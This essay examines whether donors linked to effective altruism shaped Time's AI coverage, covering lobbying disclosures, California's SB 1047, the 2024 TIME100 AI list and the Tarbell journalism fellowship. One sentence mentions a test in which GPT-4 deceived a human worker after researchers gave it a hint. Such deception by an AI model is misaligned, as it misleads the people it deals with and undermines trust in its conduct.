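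The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law, allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows who work in Senate offices. The fellows work under the senator's staff and may help write bills, but their salaries don't count as lobbying under the definition Chaudhry described. The figures OpenSecrets collects therefore include what clients report spending on lobbyists, but not fellows' pay or research grants such as the $97 million that Open Philanthropy gave to one Georgetown think tank between 2019 and 2021.

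Both accounts can be true, because Henshall relied on disclosure forms and found safety groups with tiny budgets, while Politico followed grants and salaries and found a rich network. Both articles used the word "outgunned", Henshall's to describe technology companies' advantage over everyone else, and Politico's to describe the advantage of Open Philanthropy's network over civil rights groups that wanted Congress to deal with bias and other present harms. Neither article detailed the other side's spending. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, compared the two sides and noted that five technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is over 20 times the budget for the first Horizon fellows, though a few people in the right offices may have more influence than their salaries suggest.

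Critics quoted by Politico raised two complaints about the fellowships. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might profit from rules that kept out smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy replied that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden those same two companies, and Moskovitz pledged that any returns on his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy. His pledge weakens the suggestion that he was acting for profit. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. The pledge doesn't address his complaint, because disclosure would be reasonable whatever the donor's motives.

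Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals and didn't select applicants for their belief in long-term AI risks. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also promised ideological diversity in the document and didn't require any particular worldview. Lazzaro's description of the network as "covertly" wielding influence goes too far, since Politico had found some of the placements on Horizon's own website.

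A Time reader who saw only the $80,000 figure would have badly underestimated the resources behind the AI safety cause in Washington. One sentence about the fellowships would have corrected this without changing Henshall's conclusion that technology companies dominated lobbying.

### California's SB 1047

Congress had passed no law specific to AI, so attention moved to California. In February 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to test AI models for dangerous abilities and put safeguards in place. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. The version before the assembly in early August required developers to give reasonable assurance against "critical harms", such as help in making weapons of mass destruction. Later that month, legislators changed this to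 a duty to take reasonable care. Developers would not have needed a licence and would have assessed the risks themselves, so the bill relied partly on the kind of test that METR's policy director had said in March was not ready.

On August 7, *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (Pillay and Booth, 2024) reported on a letter in which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The signatories, who had shared the letter exclusively with Time, wrote that sandwich shops faced more rules than AI systems that could cause catastrophes. The bill's opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. They argued that it would stifle innovation and hurt open-source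 developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify.

Pillay and Booth added that Li's new company had received money from Andreessen Horowitz. They gave no comparable information about the bill's supporters, and did not mention CAIS, whose Action Fund had co-sponsored the bill. They also quoted a RAND researcher on how few models the bill would cover, without saying that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND says its funders don't influence its findings, but Li could say the same of her investors, so if her connection was worth mentioning, the others were too.

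Readers learned about the co-sponsorship from Hendrycks himself. He wrote in a late-August opinion piece in Time, *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People*, that Senator Scott Wiener had approached the Action Fund the previous winter for technical suggestions and co-sponsorship. In the METR profile in March, Henshall had reported Hendrycks's case for liability laws and linked the word "laws" to *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, the announcement of SB 1047 from Wiener's office. Henshall didn't say that Hendrycks was arguing for a kind of law that his own organization was helping to pass.

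Hendrycks argued that safety rules protect an industry as well as the public. He wrote that costly new regulations halted the growth of American nuclear power for 30 years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and that AI could stall in the same way after a disaster. He also described explaining the bill to Elon Musk, who publicly endorsed it soon afterwards. He didn't mention that he advised Musk's company xAI on safety, which Henshall had reported in March.

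Hendrycks did not mention Open Philanthropy or effective altruism either. He wrote that the bill was not the work of Big Tech or of "those focused on distant future scenarios", which sounds like an answer to critics of longtermism. The second claim is debatable. The bill dealt with cyberattacks and engineered viruses, which are not distant concerns, but its co-sponsor was affiliated with a centre that had organized a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

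Time published the opposing case on August 29, the day after the state assembly passed the bill. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor in AI companies, argued that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that its maker can't guarantee nobody will build the bomb. This is a strong objection to unlimited liability but a weaker one to SB 1047. After amendments, the bill limited developers' responsibility for models that others had significantly modified, and it required developers to take reasonable care rather than guarantee that no harm would occur.

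Ng also accused some owners of proprietary models of lobbying for rules that would cripple open-source rivals. That accusation hardly applies to this bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google and OpenAI opposed it along with Meta, while Anthropic and Musk gave it cautious support. Ng urged Governor Gavin Newsom to ignore "irresponsible fear-mongering" about hypothetical harms, but didn't name the movement either.

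A co-sponsor's funding is ordinary political information, and Time could have reported its link to effective altruism in a sentence without presenting the bill as the movement's project. There was still a case for leaving the movement out. The state senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to one, and supporters such as Lessig were known for work in other fields. A reader who heard only that effective altruism was behind the bill, less than a year after Bankman-Fried's conviction, might have dismissed it for a bad reason.

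Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations" in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

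## The September 2024 list of influential people in AI, and who paid its writers

Time published its second TIME100 AI list on September 5, 2024, while SB 1047 was waiting for Governor Newsom's decision. The list included Senator Scott Wiener; Beth Barnes, the founder of METR; and Cari Tuna, who with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, was among the largest donors to AI safety. Time described Tuna's giving without naming effective altruism. A year later, critics attacked the Tarbell fellowship, which pays early-career journalists to cover AI inside newsrooms. The fellowship has supported at least two of the 2024 list's writers, and its largest donor was Tuna's grantmaker, Open Philanthropy.

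### How Time chose the names

Editors Emma Barker and Ayesha Javed led work on the list. In Time's editor's letter (2024), Sam Jacobs wrote that the magazine's journalists had interviewed their sources and consulted members of the 2023 list. Time's press release (2024) also mentions nominations from industry leaders and dozens of experts.

Ninety-one people on the 2024 list had not been on the 2023 list. Jacobs took this as a sign of how quickly the field was changing, but he also wrote that the editors were looking for new additions, so some of the turnover was deliberate. Asking the previous year's members for recommendations probably helped people those members already knew. They included safety researchers such as Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, but also Sam Altman and other heads of AI companies, and Jacobs didn't say who had recommended whom. Forty people on the new list were chief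 executives, founders or co-founders.

Time also listed critics of the AI industry. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, was one of 18 people on the cover. The AI Now Institute responded that it wanted technology to serve the public interest, "not just the bottom lines of Big Tech". The list also included Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old who campaigns against sexualized deepfakes. All three work on problems AI is already causing, which Open Philanthropy's critics accused it of neglecting.

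### Cari Tuna's entry

Time's three-paragraph *Cari Tuna* (2024) begins in 2015, when Open Philanthropy first gave over $1 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI and few people took the threat seriously. By 2024 Open Philanthropy had given away $3 billion. Roughly $400 million of this, or 13%, had gone to AI, much of it to think tanks and researchers working on potentially catastrophic threats. Tuna had also dealt directly with AI companies. Time cited a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit, and an investment in Anthropic in 2021.

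Time reported the main criticism of this spending, that it went to the most extreme dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists or goes rogue, at the expense of present harms such as bias. Tuna replied by email that "Today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks", and said she was proud to support research into how AI systems work and how to make them safe. She seems to mean that the same research helps with both kinds of problem. That may be partly right, but the criticism was about where the money went, and Time gave no figure for grants on bias.

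The three-paragraph entry never mentions effective altruism, though a few words would have been enough. That is harder to defend than leaving the movement out of an article about METR or a California bill. Time's own cover story had named Moskovitz as one of the movement's two main donors, and Tuna runs the organization that gives his money away. The movement's way of comparing causes also helps explain why Tuna, a funder of global health, put hundreds of millions of dollars into a danger most people used to ignore.

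Time credited the entry to "TIME Staff", while the entries around it carry their writers' names. So readers can't tell whether a journalist Tarbell has supported wrote about the president of Tarbell's largest donor.

### Seven other entries

The table below covers seven of the other people on the list who worked on AI safety or on testing AI for governments. Several worked on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. Time did not mention effective altruism in any of their entries.

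| Person | Writer | What Time credited them with | Link to the movement or its donors | Did Time mention the link? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | Harry Booth | Founding METR and helping Anthropic write its safety policy | METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder advised Open Philanthropy | No |
| Helen Toner | Billy Perrigo | Voting to fire Altman, then advising governments on AI | Worked for Open Philanthropy | No |
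| Jan Leike | Harry Booth | Co-leading an OpenAI safety team, then helping to lead alignment work at Anthropic | Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic | No |
| Amanda Askell | Billy Perrigo | Shaping the character of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude | Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic | No |
| Chris Olah | Billy Perrigo | Pioneering the study of what happens inside neural networks | Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which he co-founded | No |
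| Geoffrey Irving | Billy Perrigo | Alignment research, then planning the British government's response to dangerous models | None known | n/a |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Tharin Pillay | Running the US AI Safety Institute and helping to draft President Biden's executive order on AI | None known | n/a |

The investments in Anthropic don't show what Leike, Askell or Olah believes. Toner's link to effective altruism is more personal. In November 2023, Time had described her job at Open Philanthropy, and according to the website EA Crux Project, she also led a student effective altruism group in Melbourne.

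Time's *Helen Toner* gives her reasons for voting to fire Altman. By May 2024 she had said publicly that he hid his financial interest in OpenAI's startup fund, gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and lied to other directors to push her out. Two of OpenAI's new directors rejected her claims and said an independent review had found that Altman did not act improperly. If Toner is right, the board had ordinary reasons to fire a chief executive, and readers can understand the vote without knowing her philosophy. But Perrigo also wrote that policymakers around the world now sought her advice on regulating AI. Her work for a major funder of AI safety is more relevant to that advice, just as a former job at Google would be.

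Booth's entry on Barnes raises a similar issue. Time quoted Barnes as saying she left OpenAI partly to be "an independent voice". Booth also reported that Barnes had worked with Anthropic in 2023 on its pledge about safeguards, the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR had therefore helped design the rules at a company whose models it also tested. Booth didn't discuss whether this work was compatible with being independent.

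Time was more careful about disclosing its own interests. The entries on Barnes, Toner and Leike end with a note that OpenAI had an agreement to access Time's archives. Those on Leike, Askell and Olah include a note that Benioff's company, Salesforce, had invested in Anthropic. But Tuna's entry, which mentions both OpenAI and Anthropic, has no such note, and neither does Time's *Geoffrey Irving* (2024), which mentions his past job at OpenAI.

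These notes are meant to warn readers about interests that might affect the magazine. If an agreement with OpenAI needs a note, so does a reporter's stipend from donors who worry about AI. That is a reason to expect a mention of Tarbell, but not of effective altruism.

### The dispute over the Tarbell fellowship

In 2022, Cillian Crosson founded what became the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. It trains journalists, places them in newsrooms for nine months, and pays them, so the newsrooms get reporters for free. In its public fundraiser, the Tarbell Center (2025) listed 25 such placements and stipends of up to $70,000.

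The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* names four funders and describes them all as strongly connected to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy was the largest. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and the EA Infrastructure Fund also contributed. Open Philanthropy paid one grant of $575,000 to Training for Good, another organization Crosson co-founded. It filed the grant under its work to grow the community of people focused on "global catastrophic risk reduction".

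In the fall of 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the institute helped fund the fellow's pay, Tani (2025) reported in Semafor in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI had a fair point about the missing disclosure, but Tani reported that it was frustrated by who had paid for the story, not by the reporting.

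Tani also reported that Time had hosted four Tarbell fellows over several years. Naina Bajekal, who wrote the 2022 cover story and led the 2023 list, was no longer Time's executive editor and had become director of communications at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. She told Tani that Coefficient Giving had "no involvement in coverage decisions" and had every reason to believe that Tarbell and its host newsrooms followed proper editorial standards.

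As a donor's spokesperson, Bajekal was now vouching for newsrooms that included Time, her former employer. Her move doesn't show that she favoured the movement while she worked there, and she had told readers in 2022 that she gave to charities it recommends. Tani didn't report whether Bajekal had any part in bringing fellows to Time.

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. This is weak evidence of bias. The Examiner's examples include deepfakes, cheating, data centres' use of energy and bigotry in AI models, which any reporter on AI might have covered that year. Open Philanthropy's critics said it neglected the last of these subjects. The review also didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters.

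Tarbell's fundraiser is better evidence for the critics. In it, Tarbell listed "scepticism among journalists" as one reason newsrooms were failing to cover AI urgently enough. These sceptics doubted that AI could transform society within 20 years or threaten it on a large scale, and Tarbell blamed their doubt mainly on how few journalists had looked closely at the evidence. It wanted AI covered at least as urgently as climate change. An organization with these views can still produce honest journalism, but it isn't neutral about how dangerous AI is.

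Crosson replied that a strict firewall separates Tarbell's funding from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and the owner of The Verge told Tani that fellows answer to editors in their newsrooms. Crosson also accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. Tani agreed that fellows had produced real scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but thought editors should hesitate to take on journalists paid by a group with an ideological point of view. Semafor itself had taken on a fellow earlier that year and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

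The firewall addresses the charge that donors dictate stories, and neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner found a case of that. But donors who pay for reporters can influence the news without giving orders. Tarbell selects the fellows and teaches them about AI for ten weeks before they join a newsroom. Tarbell says it chooses applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." It advertised its 2025 fellowship on the EA Forum, where sceptics about AI risk are presumably less common than in the average newsroom.

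Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several Tarbell journalists had approached for articles, recommended a $10,000 donation to the centre. In a comment on the fundraiser, Hobbhahn wrote that the reporters read the papers, made fewer factual errors than most journalists and asked critical questions. One of the reporters' sources was therefore helping to fund the programme that pays them.

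### Which of Time's writers were fellows

In the 2025 fundraiser, the Tarbell Center named Harry Booth of Time as one of its placements but gave no dates. Beside the Barnes entry, Time calls Booth "a reporter at TIME", and Time's *Harry Booth* describes him as a reporter based in its London bureau. He could have been a fellow in September 2024 and joined the staff later, or he could have finished the fellowship by then.

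Time's author page, *Tharin Pillay*, describes him as an editorial fellow "currently supported by the Tarbell Fellowship". The page lists work up to June 2026, and he was already writing for Time in August 2024. Tarbell has offered to extend fellowships to as long as 24 months, so its support could have covered the whole period. It could also have started after the 2024 list, or ended before 2026 without anyone updating the page.

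Will Henshall, who wrote about METR and AI lobbying in the spring of 2024, is the least certain case. Time's *Will Henshall* also calls him an editorial fellow but doesn't say who paid for the fellowship, and the job title alone doesn't show that Tarbell did. The last article on that page is from May 2024, four months before the list came out. Tani didn't name Time's four fellows.

Time has disclosed Pillay's funding, but only on a page that most readers of an article would never open. His two entries on AI safety, Time's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024) and a profile of the researcher Katja Grace, call him an editorial fellow and don't mention Tarbell. Neither do the Barnes and Leike entries, although both carry the note about OpenAI. If Tarbell was paying Booth and Pillay then, Time should have said so beside their work.

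### Whether the money changed the articles

Booth and Pillay wrote at least 22 of the list's entries between them, going by the bylines on the entries and on Time's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2024* (2024). Most of these were about people outside AI safety, including the Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis and the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey. Booth also wrote the entry on Luccioni, a critic of the industry.

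One sentence does lean towards the donors' view. Pillay (2024) profiled Grace for her survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, most of whom put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5% or more. He wrote that the researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but the survey reported broad agreement rather than unanimity. A reporter summarizing a long survey in a few paragraphs could easily make this mistake without a donor's influence.

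Pillay and Booth's August 2024 article on SB 1047 is a better example for the critics, because it mentioned an opponent's investors but not Open Philanthropy's money on the other side. If Tarbell was supporting them by then, Open Philanthropy was also a funder of their own fellowship.

However, Time's other writers left out the same kind of information. Perrigo, a staff correspondent, wrote four of the seven entries in the table and didn't mention the movement in any of them. He and Bajekal had also omitted Toner's connections from their long 2023 profile of Altman. The omissions look more like a habit of the magazine than an effect of the fellowship. Perrigo did name the movement in the Anthropic profile, which slightly favours the critics, but one article is weak evidence.

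Pillay also asked the people he covered hard questions. He asked Kelly whether safety and innovation were in tension, how a Trump presidency would affect her institute, and whether it could do its job in a building with reported mold, leaks and pests. Booth, describing a test in which GPT-4 deceived a human worker, included the awkward detail that researchers had to give the model a hint.

The fellowship's most likely effect was that Time published more about AI. A magazine that gets reporters for free can cover the subject more, and Tarbell's donors wanted more coverage. But Time also had money coming from technology companies. Besides the OpenAI agreement, the IT company Cognizant sponsored a dinner for the 2024 list, and Time planned a special print edition for Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference.

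### Developments in 2026

The fellowship continued after the dispute. On January 1, 2026, Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* that Tarbell was recruiting again and named Time among its 2025 hosts. Stipends had risen to $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and up to $110,000 for senior ones. Time published *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) on August 27.

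On September 24, 2026, Tarbell announced that it had returned all $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, the website that hosted its 2025 fundraiser, and would no longer accept money that way. Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Bankman-Fried's trading firm.
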